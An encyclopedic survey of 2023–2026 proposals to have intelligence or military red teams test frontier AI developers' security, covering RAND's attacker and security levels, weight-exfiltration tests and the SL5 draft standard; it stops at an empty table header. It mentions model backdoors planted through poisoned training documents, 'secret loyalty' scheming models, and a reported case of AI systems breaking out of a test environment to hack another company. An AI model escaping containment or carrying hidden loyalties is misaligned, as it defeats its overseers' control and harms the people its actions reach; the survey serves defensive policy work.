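# Proposals to test frontier AI developers with nation-state-grade red teams, 2023 to 2026

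## What a state-grade red team is and why some want AI developers to face one

A state-grade red team attacks an organisation, with its permission, to find ways in before a real adversary does, using the skills, tools and resources of a capable nation's intelligence or military cyber service. Since 2023, security researchers, think tanks and some US policy documents have proposed using such teams to test frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The proposals stem from a worry about espionage. A foreign government might go to great lengths to get what these companies own, and it is unclear whether the companies could protect it.

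### What there is to steal or alter

The debate centres on a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's limits. The main study of how to protect them is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND, a US research organisation with long ties to national security work, interviewed 32 experts for the study, including six government security specialists and eight senior security staff from frontier developers.

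Weights matter most because they hold the results of all the expensive work that goes into a model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids that cost, along with the data collection and the research. The thief still needs the model's architecture (its structure before training, which is harder to keep secret) and enough computing power to run it. In 2024 RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The refusals that a developer trains into a model also offer little protection after a theft. Jeffrey Ladish, executive director of the nonprofit Palisade Research and a former member of Anthropic's security team, said in a February 2024 talk that his group had removed the safety training from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

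Weights are also the asset a company has the best chance of guarding. They take up terabytes, so a company can watch for large transfers. Most staff can use a model without reading the weights themselves, so the company can also keep the file behind a restricted interface.

Know-how leaks much more easily than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to training recipes, model designs and techniques for running models efficiently. This knowledge is worth stealing because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of it could be passed on in a conversation. A good method is in one respect more valuable than a weight file, since it improves every model the thief trains afterwards. But the thief needs chips, data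 and engineers to benefit from it, whereas a stolen weight file is usable immediately.

A state might also alter a model's files instead of stealing them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion can be a crude political slant or something more specific, such as a backdoor, in which a hidden phrase triggers bad behaviour. The most extreme form is what they call a secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for the attacker without any trigger phrase. They judged that models at the time were not yet capable of this. Backdoors are already possible, and they cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create one in models of up to 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). Because developers train on public text, an attacker can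 plant such documents without breaking in. In the scenario that opens *AI Integrity*, Chinese operatives still break in, to learn which malicious documents the company's filters would let through.

### Penetration tests, red teams and adversary emulation

Companies already pay people to attack them, in tests that vary in scope. A penetration test is a narrow search for exploitable flaws in named systems, usually over a short, fixed period. A developer might give a consultancy two weeks to examine its customer login site. The consultants would list the flaws they found, but would not test the offices, the staff or the rest of the network.

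A red team gets a goal, such as bringing back a marked file, rather than a list of systems to test. To reach it, the team might email a malicious attachment to an engineer, follow someone through a locked door or break into a supplier first. The company learns whether the attack worked and whether its defenders noticed.

Adversary emulation means copying how a particular kind of attacker works. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) calls it the defining feature of red-teaming. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Jeffrey Ladish, they got in by tricking people and needed no zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor and to defenders. A team emulating Lapsus$ would therefore try to trick employees over the phone, while a team emulating a government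 customer of NSO Group, the Israeli seller of hacking software, would need a message that can take over an iPhone without any action by its owner.

### Three activities under one name

The term "red-teaming" causes a good deal of confusion because AI researchers have borrowed it for work of their own. Sometimes it means attacking a company's people, buildings and computers to test its defences, which is a developer test. Often it means trying to get a model to do something it should refuse, for example by rewording a request until a chatbot gives instructions it should withhold. And sometimes it means measuring how well a model can hack by having it attack a practice network. The last two are model tests, since they examine what a model can do or be made to do. Most government programmes run model tests, but the proposals covered here are for developer tests only.

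AI red-teaming and traditional cyber red-teaming are rarely done by the same people. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a network or breaking into the ordinary software around a model. They want the two fields to merge because, they argue, real attackers exploit the weakest link, whether or not it is AI. Opponents answer that AI systems differ in kind from other software, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing. The case for merging is good where a product wraps a model in layers of conventional code. In a theft of weights, however, the model is mostly what the attacker is after, not the way in, though RAND lists a few routes that run through it, such as a prompt that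 makes the company's server execute the attacker's code.

A model test can also turn into a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI said its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

### How strong an attack, how strong a defence

The rest of the debate uses terms from two scales in RAND's 2024 study. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) grades attacking operations, and security level (SL1 to SL5) grades defences. Each security level should stop an operation with the same number on the OC scale.

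| Attack | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | About 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
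| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, on standard operations | About 100, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on top priorities | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The budgets understate the gap between criminals and states because each covers only a single operation. OC4 and OC5 attackers also have legal cover and can intercept communications, and OC5 attackers can use infrastructure that a state has built over decades. The top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 describes the handful of operations they care about most. "State-grade" can therefore refer to either level, even though their budgets differ by a factor of 100.

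OC3 includes both a disgruntled researcher with a valid badge and a criminal gang because, according to RAND, robust defence against either requires a comparable investment. The definition of SL5 is also more tentative than that of SL3. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its opponents, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its opponents.

### The argument for testing, and where it is open to doubt

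Proponents argue that foreign states want what frontier developers hold, but the tests that companies buy do not imitate a state's attack, so the defences that matter most against states remain untested.

The easiest part of the case to support is that states want these assets. Jeffrey Ladish recounts how Chinese state hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter, partly through less secure contractors, and some 22 million US personnel records. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a joint advisory in September 2026 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cyber agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, for industrial-scale distillation of US frontier models since late 2024. Distillation means capturing a model's outputs and using them to train a different model (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China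 Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

The advisory also supports the opposing case, because a rival that can learn from a model's answers has less need to steal its weights. But this method, known as distillation, works only on models that outsiders can query. If a developer keeps a model for its own use, a foreign intelligence service that wants it has to breach the company's security. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that states were unlikely to invest heavily in sabotaging models at the capability levels of the time, though they expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons.

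The claim about commercial tests is based largely on estimates from RAND. Its researchers listed 38 routes to a company's weights and, with their experts, scored the chance that a single operation would succeed by each route against an average technology company with basic security. For getting a spy hired, or for slipping past locks and guards, the estimate is at most 20 percent at OC3, 40 to 60 percent at OC4 and above 80 percent at OC5. For direct access to zero-days in bulk, it is 20 to 40 percent at OC3 and above 80 percent at OC5. Nine of the 38 routes (eight by RAND's own count) get the lowest score for every attacker up to OC3 and a higher score for states. A consultancy on a commercial contract will not plant employees or tap telephone networks. A larger fee alone would not let it match a state, because a state reuses tools it has already paid for and so spends far less on one more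 attack than a newcomer would.

Yet a state doesn't always need exotic tools. Social engineering, or manipulating staff, scores above 80 percent at OC3, OC4 and OC5, and so does widening a small foothold into broader access. If a gang's methods would work, a cheaper test can show it. A commercial team can also run a white-box test, in which the company hands over its system designs and source code. The team then starts with knowledge that a spy service might need months to gather. RAND asks for testers with that kind of access as early as SL3.

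This objection is strong for software but weaker for attacks that rely on people or access to buildings. Source code is no substitute for a planted employee, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the gravest threat to a developer's know-how. Imitating a state is also difficult because nobody outside government knows quite what to imitate. RAND's experts agreed far less about the capabilities of the two highest grades of attacker, OC4 and OC5, than about those of the lower grades. Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

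There is little public evidence of how good the developers' defences are, and most of it is second-hand. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) relayed a finding that both companies lack sufficient protection against state-backed hackers. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) gives more detail from the underlying *Financial Times* story, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. In February 2024, Ladish had guessed that most labs were "somewhere between" SL2 and SL3, so by these informal estimates the leaders have moved less than one level in almost three years. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a fair criticism of the rating but also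 a decent argument for giving outside testers that access.

A better reason to doubt the value of such a test is that its result may already be known. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described nation-state attackers with novel chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. A company in that position could reasonably spend its money on defences before paying anyone to defeat them. How much a test would add depends on whether the attackers identify the particular weaknesses that let them in or report only that they succeeded, which the company could have guessed.

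### From 2023 to late 2026

In 2023 RAND issued a short interim report on securing model weights, and the full study followed in 2024. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for SL5 buildings in which trained models could run. The Institute for Progress (IFP), also later, recommended that US defence and intelligence agencies work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility. CAISI is the Commerce Department body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the five levels to know-how, and Banerjee and Aarne called for teams from the US intelligence agencies to test the security of AI infrastructure. The distillation advisory came out that September and the *Financial Times* story on 4 December. Four days later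 the NSA said it was working with the labs against foreign intelligence threats that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

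## How demanding the test should be: the requirements in weight-security frameworks

RAND's 2024 study gives the fullest published answer to how demanding a developer test should be. For each of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), it describes a benchmark, which is a model system with the minimum protection its researchers consider sufficient. Every benchmark above the lowest includes some form of authorised attack. The requirements accumulate, so a company at SL4 also has to meet those for SL1 to SL3. RAND offers the benchmarks as a voluntary way for security teams to check their own plans, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

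### From a yearly review to an elite outside team

At SL1, the company's own security team, which may be a single person, looks for flaws at least once a year. No testing by outside attackers is required.

SL2 is the first level to require an outside test. An accredited third party must review the system and run a penetration test before the company may consider it secure. RAND does not specify who accredits the tester, how long the work should last or when to repeat it. The company also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its security team sends staff fake phishing emails to see who falls for them. This modest programme is designed for a relatively weak attacker, the lone professional of OC2. The SL2 threat model excludes employees who turn on the company, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system protected only to this level.

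The requirements rise sharply at SL3. The security team runs penetration tests continuously, and testers try the locks and guards as well as the computers. The company also brings in an outside team for what RAND calls advanced red-teaming. This team must be able to imitate the attacker in question. Its members should have a record of finding and exploiting flaws, and they should know how advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay in a network for months or years) operate. RAND expects such teams to include people from places like the Microsoft Security Response Center or Google's Project Zero, which hunts for zero-days.

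The company gives these attackers the designs and source code, as in a white-box test, along with staff credentials so that they can find out what a disgruntled employee could take. It also gives them any other access or information they ask for, as long as it lets them test another part of the system. For example, a team that can't get past the login page could ask to start again from an engineer's laptop.

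RAND says the team should get "significant funding to pull off complicated attacks" but gives no figure. A rough guide is the budget of the attackers that SL3 has to stop, whose OC3 operations can cost up to $1 million. A test could probably cost less than that and still be a fair imitation, because the team gets a head start.

RAND wants the team to pay special attention to the interface to the weights and to the login system that guards it. At SL3 most researchers can reach the weights only through that interface. In one of RAND's designs, staff can run any code on the server that holds the weights, but the server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate a thief would collect about 3.5 gigabytes in a year, about a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model. But a thief may need much less than the whole file, because a compressed copy of a model can work nearly as well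 as the original, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful content is at most a tenth of the file's size.

Another design does not cap output, but lets staff call only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. A red team could look for ways to abuse the certified functions. For example, someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight. RAND would let no more than 100 people run their own code on the capped server, and no more than 20 make full copies of the weights, so testers posing as insiders would also know whom to impersonate.

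### Rehearsing the theft

At SL4 the company starts to test whether data can be taken out of the systems that hold the weights. In one exercise, which some practitioners call blue-dye testing, it places software beside the weights that tries to copy itself and to contact an address on the internet. If a message gets out, the isolation has failed. In another, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for inventive ways to get data out. Both exercises skip the break-in, so they can show what might happen after one even if a red team never gets through the outer defences.

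Testers also do ongoing research into new ways to attack the weight interfaces. At SL3 they test the physical security of the company's facilities in general, while at SL4 they target the specific room or data centre that houses the weights. By SL4, RAND expects guards and electronic systems on every route in, so that even two people acting together can't enter without someone else's approval.

The outside team also needs better credentials. Besides significant experience with advanced persistent threats, it must have "a proven track record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services". This is the closest the study comes to asking for a state-grade red team, but the wording is loose enough that former defenders who spent years removing foreign spies from company networks would qualify, even if they had never planned an intrusion. RAND does not ask for a team with an intelligence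 service's stock of zero-days or its power to intercept communications, and it gives no size or budget for the team. It is much more specific about the company's own security team, which should have about 100 people, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level intruders.

SL5 adds one red-teaming requirement, that a dedicated group of top specialists search for new zero-days and other vulnerabilities that might affect the system, much as Project Zero does but with an emphasis on protecting the weights. This work is useful, but finding vulnerabilities is only part of an attack, and the benchmark does not require anyone to combine them into one. The outside testers also need no better qualifications than at SL4, although SL5 is meant to defend against OC5 operations and SL4 only against OC4.

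This is partly because RAND limited its study to measures that AI companies can take themselves and left aside what governments might do. The study therefore assigns no test to the NSA or any other agency, but the omission is not advice against one. RAND expects that a company trying to reach SL5 will probably need help from the national security community, though it says this about SL5 as a whole, not about red-teaming in particular. It also considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, so there was no finished system for a red team to attack.

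### Where the experts parted ways

RAND could place most defences on its scale according to the attacks they block. A defence belongs at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a minimal chance of using the kind of attack it blocks. Testing does not block any one kind of attack, so this method gives little guidance about how much testing each level needs. For such questions, the researchers relied on repeated rounds of comment from 32 experts and looked for reasonable compromises where the comments conflicted. Nobody built a benchmark system and attacked it. Eighteen of the experts worked or had worked at frontier developers, and six came from government national security work.

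The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed over details at SL3, where some wanted the whole benchmark a little higher and others a little lower. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

If SL3 is enough, a developer needs only a test by an elite commercial team with full access, and a state-grade team would be an expensive way to confirm the results. If nothing stops a top-priority state operation, a team that really matched one would always get in, and the developer would learn only which route it used and how much effort that took. The case for state-grade testing is strongest if the truth lies between these two views, with defences that stop some state operations and not others.

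The experts also agreed more readily on which measures belonged in each benchmark than on which of them contribute most to security. A red team could provide evidence on the second question that interviews can't, by recording which measures stopped it and which had little effect.

### Layers that each have to hold alone

The RAND study's strictest testing rule appears under company policy, separate from the items on red-teaming. From SL3 upwards, a company must maintain independent security layers, each of which should stay secure "even if all other layers are completely undermined". It needs two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises because attackers at higher levels have more zero-days. An OC3 attacker may occasionally have one, an OC4 attacker is likely to have many, and an OC5 attacker can keep producing them. Reviewers, including red teams, test each layer separately,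 and if one fails, they treat the system's security as having failed.

Suppose a company counts the cap on outgoing data as one layer of defence and the encryption of the weights as another. To test the cap, it could give the red team full control of the server behind the cap and see whether they can get out more data than the limit allows. To test the encryption, it could give them the encrypted file. If the team had to start from the public internet instead, a good firewall might stop them and leave both layers untested, even though a real attacker with a zero-day for the firewall could get past it and reach them.

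Layers of security protect much better when they fail independently. If four layers each fail against 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If the layers also share a weakness, such as the same make of chip or an administrator who controls all of them, and it has a 5% chance of defeating all four at once, the total risk becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0001), or about 5%. That is about 500 times higher, and adding more layers with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

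| Layers | Chance that all fail, with no shared flaw | Chance that all fail, with a 5% shared flaw | Chance that at least one fails, with no shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (as at SL3) | 1% | 5.95% | 19% |
| 4 (as at SL4) | 0.01% | 5.01% | 34% |
| 8 (as at SL5) | 0.000001% | 5.00% | 57% |

These figures are illustrative, and real layers would not all be equally strong, but they show what separate tests can miss. Testing each layer alone gives some idea of whether it really fails only 10% of the time. It may reveal nothing about the shared 5%, because a team attacking the encryption has no particular reason to check which other layers use the same chip. Layers that fail together are not independent by RAND's definition, but someone has to look for the suppliers, accounts and people they have in common to find this out. A planted employee with authority over several layers would also be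 a shared flaw.

The last column shows a drawback of the rule that one failed layer fails the system. If the testers are as good as the attackers, a company with eight layers fails its review more than half the time, even though it is far harder to steal from than a company with two if its layers share no flaw. A company that wanted to pass would have a reason to declare as few layers as possible, though RAND's fixed minimum for each level limits how few it could declare.

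### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) tried to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into something a company could build. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project within the Institute for Security and Technology. The task force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it aims to enable US AI labs to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. Contributors to the standard included OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The published text is version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026.

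The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is about the world's most capable attackers, but it contains no separate requirement for a penetration test or a red team. They wrote it as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, and only a few of the controls they selected involve testing of any kind.

The draft's nearest equivalent to RAND's rehearsed theft is a control that requires a company to run tests of exfiltration, the removal of data from a system, but lets the company decide how often. The guidance that Thiergart and colleagues added covers a different safeguard, a hardware limit on how much data can leave the isolated networks that hold the weights. The limit should prevent theft even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt. Once the company had set the limit, an engineer could check much of that with measuring equipment,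 without a red team, but Thiergart and colleagues list the right figure as an open question.

The other tests mostly concern what the company buys. Suppliers have to check for counterfeit parts and verify where components came from. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the company tests a sample to confirm that the host computer can't read a chip's protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity and configuration, and that it rejects firmware without a valid signature. These checks would catch a chip that doesn't work as promised, but they are less likely to catch one that an intelligence service altered carefully, especially if it altered only a few chips and none were in the sample.

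A fair explanation for the missing red team is that Thiergart and colleagues confined this first version to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs. They plan to build the complete standard on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline. This baseline incorporates FedRAMP High, the federal cloud-security controls that RAND lists at SL4, so the complete standard could include more testing. But a team that can imitate a top intelligence service also takes a long time to assemble, so the same reasoning would have justified including one in the first version.

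In other ways the draft goes further than the 2024 RAND study, which dealt only with the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect the models they call "covered", and the research behind them, against sabotage and disruption. A red team testing for sabotage would need different goals, such as getting poisoned training data past the company's screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and they have not settled how to test it.

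They also deal more concretely with shared flaws. Wherever a network link joins two sites, the company must install at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that if a state finds a flaw in one make, the other should still protect the traffic. This requirement, which follows an NSA practice known as the Rule of Two, applies only to those devices. For other critical components the draft calls for a range of suppliers "where feasible", and a company whose AI chips all come from one manufacturer would still have a common point of failure behind several of its defences. The draft has no equivalent of RAND's eight independent layers or its group of zero-day hunters.

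The draft also largely lets companies judge their own facilities. The chief security officer or a site manager certifies that the building meets the rules, which Thiergart and colleagues adapted from US government standards for rooms that hold highly classified material. They ask in an appendix whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. RAND also thought government accreditation unnecessary at SL5, but it required outsiders to attack the system from SL2 upwards. On this point, the 2026 draft is for now weaker than RAND's SL2.

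### Testing the protection of know-how

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for know-how. These correspond to the same five grades of attacker as the levels for weights, and each includes the measures from the matching level of the 2024 study. A company at ISL3 therefore needs the elite outside team, and at ISL4 that team needs experience with foreign intelligence services. A company could hold its weights at SL4 and its know-how at only ISL2 if it thought spies were more interested in the weights.

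The main new attack test comes at ISL4. By then the company has divided its research into compartments with separate encryption keys, so that people working in one can't read another's contents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want independent assessors to examine every compartment and red teams to attack the mechanisms that separate them. The assessors look for incorrect settings, forgotten access routes and everyday working habits that move material between compartments.

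The report describes an invented company that keeps its training methods in a compartment called ALPINE and its data work in one called SUMMIT. At ISL4, an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server should still learn nothing about ALPINE. A red team could test this by taking full control of SUMMIT, with the company's help, and trying to read ALPINE's files from there.

As with the rule for layers, the testers start from a position the company hopes no attacker will reach. But layers protect the same weights one behind another, whereas compartments sit side by side and each holds a different secret, so an attacker who breaks into one gets something valuable even if all the others hold. Compartments also require more testing. In 2024 RAND directed the testers' attention to the weight interfaces, but a company with a dozen compartments would need a dozen assessments, and more whenever it reorganised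 its research.

The new tests are less well matched to attacks that work through people. Spying of this kind was the experts' main worry, and three of the six attack routes that the 2026 report adds are drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, exploiting former employees and reading screens over someone's shoulder. Its defences against these are mostly training, rules and monitoring. At ISL3 the company also randomly checks how staff handle devices and sensitive papers. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add no exercise in which testers pose as, say, recruiters or conference organisers and see what researchers tell them. The phishing drills inherited from SL2 are a poor substitute, since a researcher who never clicks on a bad link may still reveal secrets in conversation.

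ISL5 adds restrictions, such as a ban on remote work and possibly living quarters on site, but again no new attack test. Like the 2024 study, the report covers only what developers can do for themselves, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that some measures at the top two levels might need government support. They drew on a smaller group than RAND did in 2024, with 20 workshop participants (half of them taking part remotely, in their own time) and eight interviews. The group disagreed about physical security, which matters for how a red team should spend its time. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against a state.

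## Who should attack: proposals for intelligence and military teams

RAND's 2024 study did not cover what governments might do, so it did not say whether intelligence or military teams should carry out the attacks. Sella Nevo, one of the study's researchers, took up that question in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (IFP, 2025). It proposes that the US government spend two to three years developing the tools to protect AI systems at SL5, even if nobody uses all of them immediately. Most of the plan concerns hardware, software, staff and buildings, but it also includes government red teams.

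### Nevo's quarterly exercises

In a two-sentence proposal, Nevo recommends that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command (which runs the US military's operations in computer networks) lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. Their teams would use zero-days, break into buildings, manipulate staff, and log in with an employee's credentials to see what a rogue insider could do. Critical findings would have to be fixed quickly. The reason given for choosing these attackers is that commercial penetration testers can't replicate the advanced techniques of state-sponsored operations.

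Nevo also explains in the plan why companies won't solve the problem themselves. A developer bears only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A developer that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that don't. Developers therefore have little reason to pay for the best attackers, even if they could hire them.

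Some evidence suggests that repairs need to be mandatory. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a US company that has advised the State Department on AI, report a former OpenAI researcher's account of a flaw that red teamers had found. OpenAI had logged the flaw in its internal documents. According to the researcher, it would have let any employee copy model weights from OpenAI's servers unnoticed, yet it went unfixed for months. This is one person's account, and the researcher did not know whether OpenAI had since fixed the flaw.

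Repair time depends on what the attackers find. A company can cancel a login within minutes, but rebuilding a data centre takes longer than three months. A security expert who often works with frontier developers told Harris and Harris that SL4 measures would take at least a year and a half to two years to put in place. A quarterly programme would run six to eight exercises in that time, and the attackers could get in the same way in every one. It would make more sense to retest such weaknesses once the repair is finished.

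Nevo's two sentences leave other basic points open. "Quarterly" could mean four exercises a year in total or four for each important system, which would be 20 a year for five developers with one system each. Nevo does not say who decides which systems are strategically important. They could include the SL5 data centres that the government would own under another part of the plan. "Live-fire" suggests attacks on working systems that hold real weights, since soldiers in a live-fire exercise use real ammunition. Some of the riskier attacks could instead take place on testbeds that Nevo wants CISA or CAISI to maintain, where specialists can try to break into AI hardware.

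### What each agency could add

Nevo does not divide the work among the three agencies, but their usual jobs suggest how they might share it.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps protect the US government's most sensitive networks. It could bring zero-days and secret methods of reading the signals that equipment gives off. Harris and Harris watched a demonstration in which attackers worked out the structure of a small AI model using only the power consumption of the hardware running it. Specialists have argued that such leaks carry too little data for a thief to steal the weights themselves, but Harris and Harris think it plausible that some states can steal weights this way under certain conditions. Outsiders can't judge the claim because much of the supporting text is blacked out. An NSA team might be able to test it at a real data centre.

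Cyber Command carries out military operations against networks, so its staff would be well suited to testing whether an enemy could disable a developer's systems. CIA officers recruit spies and know how a foreign service chooses a useful employee, befriends them over several months and obtains secrets. A team with that experience could test for weaknesses that phishing drills miss.

A good commercial team can also find zero-days, pick locks and deceive staff. But a new zero-day can cost millions of dollars to develop, and each use risks alerting defenders, who will then get the flaw fixed. A consultancy working for a fixed fee can't afford to lose many. It also can't see classified intelligence about the methods that foreign services currently use, so it has to imitate them from public information.

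The law also limits what testers can do. A developer can let them attack its own offices and computers, but it can't give them permission to hack its suppliers, tap a telephone company's lines or break into an employee's home. A foreign intelligence service can ignore these limits. It is unresolved whether US law would let intelligence and military agencies go any further against Americans at home, even with the developer's consent. Until that is settled, these agencies' main advantage over commercial testers is their knowledge and tools.

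### Other requests for government attackers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asked for NSA testing a year before Nevo did. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he lists what it would take to protect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, from the most determined states. The list includes "ongoing intense pen-testing by the NSA or similar". The chapter gives no further details of the tests, and Aschenbrenner concedes that only people with security clearances could properly explain what such protection requires.

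Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage if they copied the habits of secretive trading firms. He thinks they could not resist a state that made stealing AGI its top priority, because they lack expertise in state attacks. He notes that state hackers regularly break into Microsoft, and cites an unnamed security expert who believed that China would probably still succeed after an all-out private effort, and that only something like a government project could reduce its chances to single digits. By this reasoning, a developer should fix its ordinary weaknesses before the NSA tests its defenses.

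On a June 2024 podcast quoted in the newsletter *Control Plane*, Aschenbrenner went further, saying that intelligence agencies "need to run security for these labs". This fits poorly with the request for NSA testing. If the NSA designed a developer's defences and then attacked them, it would be assessing its own work, and its testers might share its designers' blind spots.

Harris and Harris make two separate requests for attack testing. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, and in November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The data centre's security lead said it would take at least six months to get the site running again. Harris and Harris value the facility at $2 billion and say none of the widely used assessments they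 know of had considered the threat. One operator said simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack.

They therefore want current and former special operators to help red-team new data centres for frontier models during design and construction, in coordination with the US government. The work could start with a single AI chip or a group of eight, so that builders could fix any flaws before ordering thousands. The testing would cover destruction as well as theft. Destruction matters even to a company worried only about theft of its weights, because if saboteurs disabled its most secure site, it might have to move its models somewhere less secure.

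Harris and Harris want the NSA to work directly with every frontier lab, "alongside private sector red teams", and say this work should include "very robust pentesting". They don't say whether the NSA would carry out attacks itself or help companies fix what the private teams find. Elsewhere they argue that only national security agencies can identify the worst vulnerabilities to state attack, which suggests they want the NSA to do some of the attacking.

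The data centre visit is the most concrete evidence in any of these proposals, but it does not show that serving government staff have to do the testing. The visitors included former special forces operators, and they found a serious weakness by walking around and asking questions. Their finding was an expert opinion about an attack nobody carried out, and the method is redacted in the published version.

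METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggested voluntary testing in *Response to Request for Information* (2025), its comments on the planned US AI Action Plan. It asked the government to consider red-teaming companies' security at the level of a "nation-state actor", but only at a company's request. METR did not name an agency to do this. Its proposal avoids forcing companies to take part, but those with the weakest defences may be the least likely to ask.

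Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, also published by IFP, proposes using red teams to find out whether an attacker could plant a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The teams would test how leading developers select their training data and refine their models after the main training run. A new office would lead a larger version of the programme. Banerjee and Aarne's call for intelligence-agency teams has a similar aim.

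### Requests for help without attacks

Several authors make much the same argument about foreign spies but ask the government for help other than attack testing. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that expecting companies to defend themselves against a determined state "is a recipe for failure". For the highest-risk models, Arnold wants security clearances for staff, a classification system that treats models as state secrets, and data centres that the government audits. Such an audit might confirm that a data centre has the required locks and alarms without anyone trying to get past them. Arnold also supports a bill under which the NSA's AI Security Center would write a security playbook, and adds that the Center will need help from the FBI's counterintelligence division.

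Gladstone's earlier report, *Defense in Depth* (2024) by Harris, Harris and Beall, was written for review by the State Department. Its executive summary warns that advanced models could be stolen from US developers, and proposes interim safeguards, a task force to oversee them and eventually a regulator that could license AI development. The summary does not mention having government teams attack developers to test their security. The two Harrises' 2025 requests for red teams and NSA help with penetration testing are much more specific about how to check a developer's defences.

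The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes that CISA, the NSA and the FBI publish voluntary guidelines, and that the intelligence agencies identify foreign efforts against developers and warn the companies. It also doesn't call for test attacks. These measures would cost less than a red team and could reach every developer at once. But a company warned about a method of attack would still have to work out whether the method would succeed against its own systems.

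Two similar-sounding uses of government testers have targets other than AI developers. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls for CISA and the NSA to use AI to expand penetration testing and red-teaming of federal networks. The voluntary framework that the White House completed in August 2026 covers tests of models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

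| Proposal | Attacker | Target | Methods | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
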